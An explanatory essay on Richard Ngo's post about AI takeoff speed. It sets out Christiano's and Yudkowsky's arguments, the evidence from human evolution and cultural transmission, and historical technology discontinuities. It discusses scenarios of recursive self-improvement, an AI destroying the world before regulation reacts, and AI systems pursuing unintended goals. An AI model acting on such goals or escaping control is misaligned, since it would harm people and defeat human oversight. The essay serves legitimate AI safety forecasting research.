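# Richard Ngo's "Continuing the takeoffs debate" and what takeoff speed means for AI safety

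## What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a short 2020 post by AI safety researcher Richard Ngo, examines one argument from a longer dispute about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work humans can do. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects a discontinuous takeoff, in which AI jumps to decisive capability before weaker systems have transformed the world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a continuous takeoff, in which somewhat weaker AI transforms the world first. Most of the literature calls these views "fast" and "slow" takeoff.

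The dispute goes back to 2008, when Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself very quickly. Christiano took over the gradualist side with a 2018 post called "Takeoff speeds", as Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Ngo focused on Christiano's answer to one piece of evidence, the rise of humans over chimpanzees, because he thought the answer was influential and found that hardly anyone had examined it.

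### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats the central question about takeoff as how much problem-solving ability a mind gets back when it uses that ability to build better minds. If every further gain takes ten times as much effort as the last, self-improvement soon stalls. He looks for signs of steeply rising difficulty in hominid evolution, because it is the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence, and he finds none.

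Evolution took roughly 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*. Yudkowsky anticipates the objection that these species are arbitrary markers and relies instead on brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat anatomy, which he thinks advanced at a steady or somewhat increasing pace.

Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's and uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had been worth little, each more efficient neural design would have let the brain shrink and save energy. The brain grew instead, so he infers that better designs must have raised the payoff from additional brain tissue. He also argues that steeply falling returns should have left hominids with close rivals, because chimpanzees would have had time to develop a simple protolanguage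 while our ancestors slowly progressed from one to full syntax.

There is an obvious gap here. Selection may have concentrated on brains as hominids came to compete by wit, in which case far more evolutionary effort went into the later steps than the dates suggest. Yudkowsky thinks this almost certainly happened. His answer comes from population genetics: a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of size *N* it needs about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, that means a 6% chance and 875 generations. At a 0.3% advantage the chance drops to 0.6% and the wait grows to about 8,750 generations. If late improvements to the brain had each been worth very little, hardly any would have spread. (He allows that sexual selection muddies this, since it can reward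 a slight edge in cleverness with a great many offspring.)

Yudkowsky expects AI to improve faster than hominids did because an AI could work on its own algorithms and buy more hardware. Natural selection acted on hominid brains from outside, and no hominid could use its new intelligence to redesign its own neurons. In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky compared the difference to a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed, the distance covered grows linearly with time, but if the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. Recursive self-improvement involves the same kind of feedback, because AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. Yudkowsky adds that engineers have foresight. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel because the intermediate forms are hard to come by, whereas an engineer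 can draw the finished wheel. He therefore expects any particular self-improving AI either to get stuck early or to break through into very rapid growth.

The fossil evidence gives Yudkowsky's conclusion only limited support. It concerns one lineage, and he says that the growth of the brain shows very little about the size of the returns, except that they did not fall off sharply. Extending the argument from hominids to AI depends on AI reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself, and the fossil record contains no example of a species rebuilding its own brain. Yudkowsky also considers the objection that humans gained most of their advantage by crossing a one-time threshold, such as pooling knowledge through language. He accepts that there are thresholds but doubts that a species as young as ours has already passed all the important ones.

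### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

Christiano's basic argument is that a somewhat worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an effect as the real one. He concludes that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have built a merely very powerful one, and the world will already be changing rapidly. He thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

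Christiano also gave a test for the claim. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling has to finish first because any year in which output doubles lies inside some four-year period in which it at least doubles, so otherwise every takeoff would count as slow. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19), compared with 100% for doubling in one year. Alexander puts the current doubling time at about 25 years, or growth of 2.8% a year, so even the "slow" stage means growing almost seven times as fast as today. He reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

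"Slow" is a misleading word for the takeoff Christiano expects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days, according to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate on Bostrom's scale. Christiano's slow takeoff also brings large effects *earlier* relative to AGI, since weaker systems have already changed the economy by the time AGI arrives.

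*A slow takeoff might still look fast* uses a simple model to show how little warning the test guarantees. The model assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human labour and that AI output triples every year. In the figures below, human output stays at 100, and years are counted back from the one in which AI output matches it.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
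| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Total output nearly doubles over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling, so this economy passes Christiano's test. Yet AI accounts for about 1% of output at the start, growth in the first year looks unremarkable, and four years later output is doubling annually. Alexander makes the same point in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* by comparing takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but which nobody would want to ski down.

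### Continuity and speed

The labels combine three questions that can have different answers: whether the technology itself improves smoothly, whether its effects on the world grow smoothly, and how many months or years it all takes. On the first question, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would match it. If a score has been rising by two points a year and one invention adds twenty, that is a ten-year discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the phrase "continuous, but fast" for Christiano's view, and the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also treats speed and continuity under separate headings.

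AI can improve smoothly and still change society abruptly. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. Regulation can also keep gradual progress from showing up in the economy. Yudkowsky has suggested that AI might destroy the world before ordinary people can buy a self-driving car, because selling the cars requires government approval, which an AI would not need to cause a catastrophe. In that case, people would get no warning from economic output, even if the underlying systems had improved gradually.

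This matters most for recursive self-improvement. Christiano's answer to that argument is that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 with a comparison to nuclear reactors. In a reactor each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, and the multiplication factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. After *n* generations, a starting stock has been multiplied by *k*^*n*. Here is what happens to a million neutrons on either side of *k* = 1:

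| Multiplication factor | After 1,000 generations | After 10,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | about 368,000 | about 45 |
| 1.001 | about 2.7 million | about 21.9 billion |

The two factors differ by 0.2%. After 1,000 generations the outcomes differ about sevenfold, and after 10,000 by a factor of nearly 500 million. The formula is continuous, but someone who raised *k* very gradually would still see one regime change into a completely different one.

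Calendar speed also depends on how long each generation takes. The physicist Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining reactor in Chicago in 1942 with a neutron multiplication factor, *k*, of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons arrive late, after short-lived fission products break down. Yudkowsky notes that if immediate neutrons alone had produced the same factor, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. A generation of AI improvement might likewise take years if it has to wait for new chip factories, or far less if rewriting software is enough.

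The reactor comparison does not show that AI has a threshold of this kind, and when Yudkowsky introduced the Chicago reactor in 2013, he warned that he did not intend it as an argument by analogy. The comparison can also support Christiano's view. The table assumes that nothing adds neutrons from outside. With a steady outside supply, a reactor below the threshold settles at 1/(1 − *k*) times that supply, which is ten times when *k* is 0.9, a hundred times at 0.99 and a thousand times at 0.999. Fermi's team saw the neutron level climb and then level off each time they drew the control rod out a little further. If human researchers are the outside supply, AI that cannot yet sustain its own improvement could still multiply their work enormously. The shape of the takeoff would then depend heavily on how long AI spends just below the threshold. A few years there could produce Christiano's four-year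 doubling, while a few weeks would look like Yudkowsky's jump to everyone outside the laboratory.

Hanson holds a third position: AI moves the economy onto a steeper exponential curve, and no single system leaps ahead of the rest. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum essay, *Economics Of The Singularity*, he writes that output doubled about every 900 years under farming and doubles about every 15 under industry. Econlib (2008) quotes his forecast that a similar transition would make growth another 60 to 250 times faster, with output doubling every week to a month. (Dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three months to three weeks.) In *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, he describes the economy reaching monthly doublings within about five years. Hanson therefore also expects fast growth, but he thinks it will settle at a new doubling time, whereas Christiano expects doubling times to keep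 shrinking. Yudkowsky objected in 2008 that a self-improving AI would have no reason to stay within one-month doublings. Ngo would prefer future work to class Christiano and Yudkowsky together as "fast" and test both views against Hanson's.

### The changing selection pressures argument

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument for a discontinuous takeoff. The version at issue is simpler than Yudkowsky's analysis of returns. Within a few million years of splitting from chimpanzees, humans became vastly more capable, much faster than earlier animals had improved, so AI may at some point surge in the same way. Christiano's reply is that evolution was not trying to produce what made humans powerful. Natural selection cannot look ahead to what will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge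 on, even though a group that accumulates knowledge can dominate the planet. Ngo named this the changing selection pressures argument. It can be set out as follows:

1. Humans owe their sudden rise largely to accumulated culture, including technology and science.
2. Evolution had not been selecting for the ability to accumulate culture, so simple changes to chimpanzees would have made them much better at it. **(Ngo's first test)**
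3. A process that selects steadily for some quality tends to improve it smoothly, while qualities it ignores can change abruptly.
4. AI developers will select for usefulness throughout, and will keep pursuing simple changes that make AI much more useful. **(Ngo's second test)**
5. Therefore the abrupt rise of humans is little reason to expect an abrupt rise in the usefulness of AI.

Alexander explains the idea with the example of a company that designs brilliant products but has never set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight, though the products are no better. Only a company indifferent to profit would have gone years without a sales department, and Christiano expects AI companies to care a great deal about profit.

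If the argument works, it only removes a reason to expect a jump. The positive case for continuity still has to come from Christiano's claim about slightly worse versions. The argument also doesn't address the point about reinvestment, since an AI that redesigns itself would be doing something evolution never did, whatever evolution was selecting for. In his 2021 answer to Christiano, Yudkowsky also rejected the account of chimpanzees, saying that what they lack is generality. Christiano's version of the second premise covers technology and science as well as culture. Ngo narrows it to culture, arguing that intellectual work depends on absorbing what others have learned and that an early form of culture is much easier to imagine in an animal than an early form of science.

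## First premise: evolution was not selecting for culture

Ngo's first test is whether any simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he puts the probability that such changes exist at 50%, though he found the question very hard to state precisely.

### Why other animals lack culture

Ngo divides the abilities behind human intelligence into general cognitive skills such as memory and abstraction, social skills such as reading emotions, and cultural skills, meaning language, imitation and teaching. He thinks chimpanzees have pretty good general and social skills but seriously lack cultural ones. No other animal has even a simple protolanguage, including parrots, which can easily form words. Ngo considers three explanations and gives his credence that each is the most important one.

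| Why other species lack advanced cultural skills | Ngo's credence | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Abrupt gains |
| Natural selection does not directly favour culture in such species | 45% | Gradual gains, if developers select for usefulness |
| Cultural skills are too complex for such species to acquire | 15% | Abrupt gains |

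These add up to 55% for explanations that point to a jump, but Ngo calls the numbers very rough.

Christiano's argument depends on the explanation that evolution was not selecting for culture. Language is no use without a listener, so the first animal with a talent for it gains little. Speakers may also lie, and listeners may never return the favour. Ngo doubts that these obstacles were decisive. Many altruistic behaviours face them too and have evolved anyway, for example by starting among relatives, and the biologist Kevin Laland has suggested that language began the same way. If chimpanzees evolved altruism, it is odd that they never developed a simple culture, which would supposedly have helped them even more. Ngo still gives the selection explanation a 45% probability, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection would give chimpanzees useful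 cultural skills.

He also wants more examples of evolution missing an important leap. His best candidates are multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared.

The idea that cultural skills are too complex is the hardest to assess. Human infants pick up language very easily, and if that ability builds on earlier improvements in general cognition, chimpanzees may not have been able to evolve it quickly. If so, AI could gain some important skills very quickly once it had the prerequisites, even if developers had been trying to build those skills all along.

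If culture is of little use below a certain level of ability, AI might likewise gain little from some skill until it has others. Ngo mentions work by the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who linked the growth of the human brain to life in larger groups. Culture may be much more useful when there are more people to learn from. But Ngo's main evidence concerns copying errors.

### How much copying accuracy matters

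Transmission fidelity is the probability that a learner copies a skill correctly. Suppose one individual teaches another, who teaches a third, and so on until somebody gets it wrong. With fidelity *p*, the expected number of individuals who hold the skill, counting the first, is 1 + *p* + *p*² + … = 1/(1 − *p*). Raising fidelity from 90% to 95% doubles the chain from 10 individuals to 20 on average, while raising it from 50% to 55% only lengthens the chain from 2 to about 2.2. If a species' memory and attention improved steadily, its skills could therefore start lasting much longer as copying became nearly perfect.

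Ngo writes that experiments by Lewis and Laland suggest that the usefulness of culture rises exponentially with fidelity. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, ran a computer simulation, and the exponential relationship they discuss is between fidelity and how long a skill survives in a population, not how useful the resulting culture is. They took this relationship from earlier modelling by Enquist and colleagues and confirmed it mathematically. "Exponentially" also doesn't quite fit Ngo's example. Exponential growth would lengthen the chain by the same factor for every five-point increase in fidelity, whereas 1/(1 − *p*) grows by 11% between 50% and 55% and by 100% between 90% and 95%.

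The simulation tracks a population's stock of skills over 5,000 events, starting with two of ten possible simple skills. In each event, the population invents a simple skill, combines two skills it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Less useful skills are more likely to be lost. Lewis and Laland used the loss rate as a stand-in for fidelity, since skills that learners copy badly soon die out, and varied it from 20% to 70% of events.

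Cumulative culture developed only when losses made up no more than half of all events. It was limited at exactly half, rose sharply at 40%, and became almost unavoidable below that. The loss rate explained 75% of the variation in the overall measure of cumulative culture, compared with 30% for the rate of combination. The rate of brand-new invention made no significant difference.

So the model does contain a threshold, which supports Ngo's argument about as well as an exponential would. But the threshold arises largely because most events in the model either add a skill or remove one, so the number of skills can grow in the long run only if additions outnumber losses. Loss still mattered most in a second version, where the rates varied independently. Passing the threshold didn't guarantee explosive growth. In one example with 40% losses, the number of skills levelled off below 80, while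 in another it grew exponentially into the hundreds because that population did more combining and modifying and less inventing from scratch. Lewis and Laland also note that nobody had data on fidelity in different species, so their model cannot show how far chimpanzees are from the threshold or how quickly our ancestors crossed it.

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) describes a later simulation in which brains and learning habits both evolve. If social learning was already widespread, social learning and large brains evolved together under a wide range of conditions once fidelity passed 85%. If most animals began by learning on their own, which the researchers consider more plausible, fidelity had to be close to 100%. They admit that their assumptions may exaggerate the effect, but it fits other models in which a species has to cross a "fitness valley" because relying a little on what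 others know leaves an animal worse off, even if relying on it heavily would leave it better off.

Such a valley makes Ngo's explanations harder to tell apart. Early culture would be useless to the animals that had it, but a breeder who selected for culture itself could push a population across the valley. Christiano expects AI developers to be in roughly the breeder's position.

Another objection, from a commenter on Ngo's post, was that some skills are easier to pass on than others, as catching a fish is easier to teach than building a house. As fidelity rises, each skill may go abruptly from dying out to persisting, but if this happens at different levels of fidelity for different skills, the number of skills a species can keep might still rise smoothly. Ngo thought this was a good point. He had meant the calculation only as an intuition, which the simulations then backed up, and he added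 that fidelity probably matters more when some skills are prerequisites for others.

### What a "yes" would mean

Readers of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* disagreed about what a yes to Ngo's question would imply. Ngo meant a yes to support Christiano, because if simple changes were available, evolution had passed them over, and developers looking for useful changes would not. Some commenters thought a yes would count against Christiano. They argued that if a simple change to an ape's brain can lead to civilisation, a simple change to a neural network might bring an equally large jump, and researchers are more likely to find a simple change than a complicated one.

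Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the answer was obviously yes, since humans did evolve. The only alternative he could see was an extraordinarily lucky mutation that altered 50 things at once. He saw the real question as whether AI developers would miss such changes.

Ngo responded by defining "simple" changes as those that moderately strong selection for early culture could produce in, say, 100,000 years, far less than the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. At 25 years per generation, that is 4,000 generations, enough for four mutations like the one in Yudkowsky's 3% example to spread one after another, and for many more to spread at the same time. Under this definition, the existence of humans no longer settles the question.

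He also offered a version he found more intuitive, in which people breed monkeys, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation, until the monkeys eventually build one. Ngo asked whether their progress would be much smoother than ours was. He expected Christiano to say yes, but leaned slightly towards no himself. He picked monkeys because a sharp jump may already have been unavoidable by the time chimpanzees existed. Shah agreed with the answer Ngo expected from Christiano, provided the breeders could reward signs of intelligence and culture along the way.

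Ngo and Shah also disagreed about what Christiano's view implies. Ngo took it to mean that early culture would have helped many species reproduce, but that evolution had not selected for it. Shah rejected that reading and asked whether a monkey born with a little culture would really have more offspring. Christiano's argument works better if it would not, because natural selection would then not have favoured culture. The fitness valley in the simulations supports Shah on this point, at least for animals that start out learning alone.

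### The 2021 exchanges

Yudkowsky and Ngo returned to the subject in a series of written debates in 2021. Yudkowsky accepted that progress should look somewhat different when researchers aim at generality, which natural selection never did. But he thought the human case still shows what kinds of minds are possible. Natural selection works by adding genes, and few genes separate us from chimpanzees. Yet brains that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans turned out to be able to build nuclear plants. Yudkowsky concluded that some small changes in design make a mind far more general, whatever process finds them.

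Christiano answered that developers want generality, so they should find it early, while their systems are still weak in other ways. Yudkowsky considered that very plausible but denied that it would give the world several years to adjust, because someone could then run the same crude system with a hundred times more computing power. We can learn little about this from human evolution, since no hominid could enlarge its brain a hundredfold once it had become more general.

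Ngo had meanwhile moved towards Christiano's view, and now defended what he called a more specific version of Christiano's claim. He thought a major change in the brain's algorithms was unlikely, because human and chimpanzee brains are so similar and diverged so recently. He attributed the gap between humans and chimpanzees to bigger brains, to small adaptations in motivation and attention (human infants focus on language and mimicry, for example), and to growing up in a rich culture. Chimpanzees evolved without any accumulated culture, so there was little selection for applying their intelligence to technology. AI systems train on human language from the start, so Ngo expected no large gain from introducing them to culture later.

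In 2020 Ngo had used copying errors to suggest that AI might improve abruptly, but by 2021 he was using them to explain why culture had stayed so limited before humans. That explanation makes the human jump a one-off that AI has already skipped.

Ngo's account implies that chimpanzees with human-like motivation to learn and cooperate, raised in a culture as rich as ours, could do a range of manual jobs and perhaps operate machinery. He found the results from chimpanzees raised in human families, such as Washoe, moderately impressive but very uncertain, and he suspected a bias towards positive findings. These chimpanzees had the upbringing but not the motivation, so their failures are only weak evidence against his account.

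Yudkowsky replied that AI would have advantages over human brains, which cannot be scaled up or joined together, whereas a developer can run more of an AI. He also expected the history of AI to have some odd thresholds if human history had one at culture. Ngo thought people would make these thresholds less abrupt by doing whatever the AI could not yet do. He suggested that our ancestors would also have developed more gradually if they had been able to learn culture from another intelligent species.

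Carl Shulman, who commented on Ngo's draft, identified one place where a threshold might appear. Copying a skill down a long chain of learners is a matter of repeated success, and so is following a long chain of reasoning. If a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it, small gains in reliability have dramatic effects:

| Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 50 steps |
|---|---|
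| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |

Shulman thought this could matter in programming, engineering, management, strategy and persuasion. He also raised the possibility of new forms of "super-culture" that would not work with humans.

Training on human culture doesn't rule out gains of this sort, so Shulman found a gap in Ngo's account. But these gains don't have to produce a jump in overall usefulness, because tasks differ in length just as fishing and house-building differ in difficulty. If the error rate per step halves every year, the longest task that an AI completes half the time roughly doubles every year, which is very fast but steady growth.

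### Did animals lose what they learned?

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope quantified the idea that culture was a one-off. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical point in training when an AI's abilities suddenly start growing much faster. On Pope's account, animals learn a lot during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and only genes carry information forward. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned.

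Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of this learning enters lasting culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

Nobody trains AI the way Pope says evolution worked. To copy it, a developer would have to do an enormous number of small training runs, discard what each model had learned, and slightly adjust the starting point for the next batch. In practice, most of the computing power goes into a single large run. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes relatively little because each leading model uses so much more computing power than the one before. If the increase were tenfold each time, all the earlier models together would have used only 11% as much as the newest one.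 He therefore sees no comparable overhang in AI, meaning a stock of unused resources that a late insight could exploit all at once. He still thinks a fast takeoff could happen if AI systems start doing AI research or gathering their own training data, but he denies that human evolution is evidence for it.

Pope's essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which prompted Jan Kulveit to write a rebuttal, *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough*. Kulveit calls Pope's version of evolutionary history somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways to pass on information without genes, including teaching, imitation and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons are "mirror neurons", which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Kulveit takes these as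 evidence of a powerful channel for imitation. If animals already had such channels, it is surprising that they did not take advantage of so large a benefit.

Kulveit suggests that the decisive event may have been the start of cultural evolution itself, when ideas began spreading to more than one new mind on average. This resembles a reactor's multiplication factor passing 1. To show how this differs from Pope's story, he imagines a world where repeating one exact string of 128 bits lets an ancestor cast a useful spell. Our ancestors might have been able to copy strings of that length long before anyone found the right one. The jump would then depend on a discovery, and could not be predicted from improvements in copying.

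Kulveit also warns against using modern humans to infer what caused the change that set our species apart. Children today absorb far more than young chimpanzees do, but humans have evolved in the presence of culture for about ten thousand generations, so this ability may be a result of that change rather than its cause.

Pope answered that animals were already getting all they could from the other channels. A beaver's dam or a lesson in foraging gives each generation roughly the same head start, whereas human culture passes on more each time. This answer preserves his distinction between humans and other animals but, as Kulveit objected, doesn't explain why only humans began to accumulate culture. This matters because Pope's conclusion about AI depends on knowing the cause and knowing that AI development lacks it. Kulveit also observed that GPT-4 forgot whatever a user had explained once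 the user opened a new chat, which looks much like the loss of learning that Pope attributes to animals. Even so, Kulveit shares Pope's scepticism about drawing strong conclusions from human evolution, including the conclusion that AI will advance in jumps.

It isn't clear when the human jump took place. One commenter on Kulveit's post dated it to around the origin of our species, contrasting 300,000 years of accelerating human technology with what the commenter said were 500,000 years of unchanged Neanderthal toolmaking. This overstates the contrast, since Lewis and Laland describe an advance in stone tools associated with Neanderthals from about 200,000 years ago. Another commenter thought that early *Homo sapiens* was only moderately more capable than its rivals and that the sharp break came with farming, which began about 12,000 years ago and arose independently in six places. If so,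 the steepest part of the human rise came long after our species evolved, and accumulated culture explains it better than a small change in brain design.

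## Second premise: AI developers will keep aiming at what is useful

Even if evolution overlooked something simple and important for millions of years, Christiano's argument fails if AI researchers are prone to similar oversights. Ngo's second test in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* is therefore whether humans will continually pursue all simple yet powerful changes to AI. He put the probability at 30%.

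Researchers can miss a good idea because nobody thinks of it or because their field has dismissed it. Ngo's example of a dismissed idea is neural networks, which now underlie nearly all leading AI. The field dismissed their potential after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book on the limits of simple neural networks. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen an animal learn from culture would have predicted that it could give chimpanzees a huge advantage. AI researchers can at least use the human brain as a model, but he points out that they have made little progress in understanding how or why it works.

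The word "all" makes this test hard to pass, because a single missed idea is enough for a "no". But a late discovery only produces a jump if it makes AI much more useful at once.

### Jumps in other technologies

Ngo expected Christiano to make roughly this reply, citing evidence that late discoveries rarely cause sharp changes in the measures people care about. The evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the team expanded until 2020. They collected 38 historical trends, from ship sizes to chess ratings, and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equalled. They counted jumps of more than ten years as discontinuities and those of more than a hundred as large ones. They called a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record fell well outside it.

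| | Over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

The 12 trends are 32% of the 38 examined, but the team treats this figure as a loose upper bound because it had looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. Grace (2020), a member of the team, wrote in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of the technologies surveyed.

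Where the jumps occur matters more for Christiano's argument, because he expects smooth progress in whatever people are trying to improve. Of the 88 discontinuities, 73 came from 16 trends in product features such as the size of ships. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as how much cotton one person can clean in a day, and these had only two discontinuities, neither large. That fits Christiano's view, but six trends are not many, and Grace left open whether trends jump less when people work harder on them directly. The two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no discontinuities of ten years or more, though the image recognition data covered only 2010 to 2012.

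Nuclear weapons are a possible exception. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress. People had wanted stronger explosives all along, so steady effort did not guarantee steady improvement. But AI Impacts found no clear gain in explosive power per dollar, so whether the bomb was a jump in usefulness depends on whether its users cared more about weight or cost.

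Smooth progress in one ability can also cause a jump in another. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but this didn't affect the transatlantic speed record until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one first did so in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. An AI might similarly improve for years at a skill that has little practical use until another skill catches up. Grace notes that people could plausibly have predicted one jump of this kind, the arrival of intercontinental missiles, by tracking the speed of rockets.

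### How AI may differ

Ngo doubts that other technologies are a good guide, because people do not design the details of modern AI. An automatic optimiser, such as gradient descent, sets a neural network's internal values during training. Human insight shapes only high-level choices, such as what kind of network to train and what to train it on.

This makes computing power, or "compute", a major source of progress alongside human ideas. Ngo calls compute and insight substitutes if an insight matters less when more compute is available, and complements if it matters more. The table shows the difference using invented numbers. In the first row, performance equals the amount of compute, and the insight adds a fixed 1,000 units. In the second, performance equals compute raised to the power 0.5, and the insight raises the exponent to 0.6.

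| Effect of the insight | Gain at 10³ units of compute | Gain at 10⁶ units | Gain at 10¹⁰ units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 1,000 units of performance (substitutes) | 2-fold | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| Raises the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 (complements) | 2-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |

If compute and insight are substitutes, growing compute smooths out the effect of irregular discoveries. If they are complements, a delay in finding an insight makes the eventual jump bigger, because an overhang of compute builds up in the meantime.

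Ngo's best guess was that the two used to be substitutes, when AI relied heavily on expert knowledge of each subject, and that they were becoming complements. Researchers had begun to take seriously the "bitter lesson" that general methods with more compute tend to beat methods built on human expertise. He was very uncertain about this, but he thought the fairest comparisons would be with fields that depend directly on a resource whose price is falling exponentially, such as those that use DNA sequencing. The AI Impacts study did not set out to sample such fields.

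Optimisers also leave researchers with a poor understanding of what they have built, whereas engineers in other fields know much more about the low-level details of their designs. Ngo argues that AI researchers are more likely to miss an important idea because their high-level intuitions have little connection to whatever makes the networks work.

Even researchers who know what they want may be unable to specify it to the optimiser. Good feedback may be hard to provide, or the right training environments hard to build. Training may then produce abilities other than the ones the developers wanted, which Ngo calls *capabilities misspecification*. He thought developers might reach AGI by training on whatever demanding tasks are easiest to measure and hoping that the skills carry over, as happened with the language model GPT-3. In that case, the developers' aim of building something useful would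 not help much, since the optimiser would be selecting for something else, as evolution was.

Christiano had accepted that individual training runs can suddenly start to favour a new skill, but not that the field as a whole does. Ngo found this plausible as a description of the past, but he compared these sudden shifts to AI systems pursuing unintended goals, which had also been a problem only in isolated cases and which many researchers expected to get worse. He agreed with Christiano that people can fill in for whatever an AI cannot do, whereas an animal has to be good at everything it needs to survive. Christiano made this point again in 2021.

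### Does the target matter more than the skill?

Rohin Shah thought Ngo's question revealed little about takeoff. In his view, Christiano's argument depends on what a process selects for, not on how well it selects. Even if developers selected as clumsily as evolution does, Shah would expect a continuous takeoff as long as they kept judging AI systems by their usefulness.

Ngo gave the example of studying physics for years and then needing abstract algebra for research on general relativity. After so much physics, he would learn the algebra unusually fast. His ability in algebra would jump while his ability in physics rose steadily, but it would be strange to call his earlier ignorance of algebra an oversight, because he had been trying to learn physics.

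Shah also thought it odd to expect more jumps from less competent developers, since discovering something like nuclear weapons takes deep understanding. Ngo replied that developers are clever enough to find simple, powerful changes when they look in the right direction, but will spend long periods looking in the wrong one. He agreed that developers incapable of big breakthroughs would cause fewer jumps.

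Ngo argued that because culture eventually helps fitness so much, one can say either that evolution was not selecting for culture or that it was selecting for fitness badly. Shah found the second description unhelpful for making predictions, though he did not think it was wrong. To be convinced, he wanted an argument that developers are not selecting for intelligence.

Of Ngo's arguments, capabilities misspecification comes closest to explaining why developers might aim at the wrong target, because the optimiser works towards a measurable stand-in for what they want. His argument about compute doesn't depend on such a mistake. Researchers could aim at exactly the right thing but lack one idea until their hardware had become a thousand times more powerful. Shah's objection does not rule this out.

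### Combining the two premises

Ngo gave a 50% chance of "yes" to his question about chimpanzees and 30% to his question about AI developers. If Christiano's argument needs a "yes" to both, and the answers are independent, it has a 0.5 × 0.3 = 15% chance of succeeding. One commenter did this calculation and asked why Ngo had not moved further towards a discontinuous takeoff, given an 85% chance that Christiano was wrong.

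The answers may not be independent, and Ngo said he found the two questions hard to separate. If a "yes" to one always came with a "no" to the other, the argument would certainly fail. If a "yes" about developers always came with a "yes" about chimpanzees, both would hold 30% of the time and the argument would fail 70% of the time. Given Ngo's two estimates, the probability that the argument fails could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

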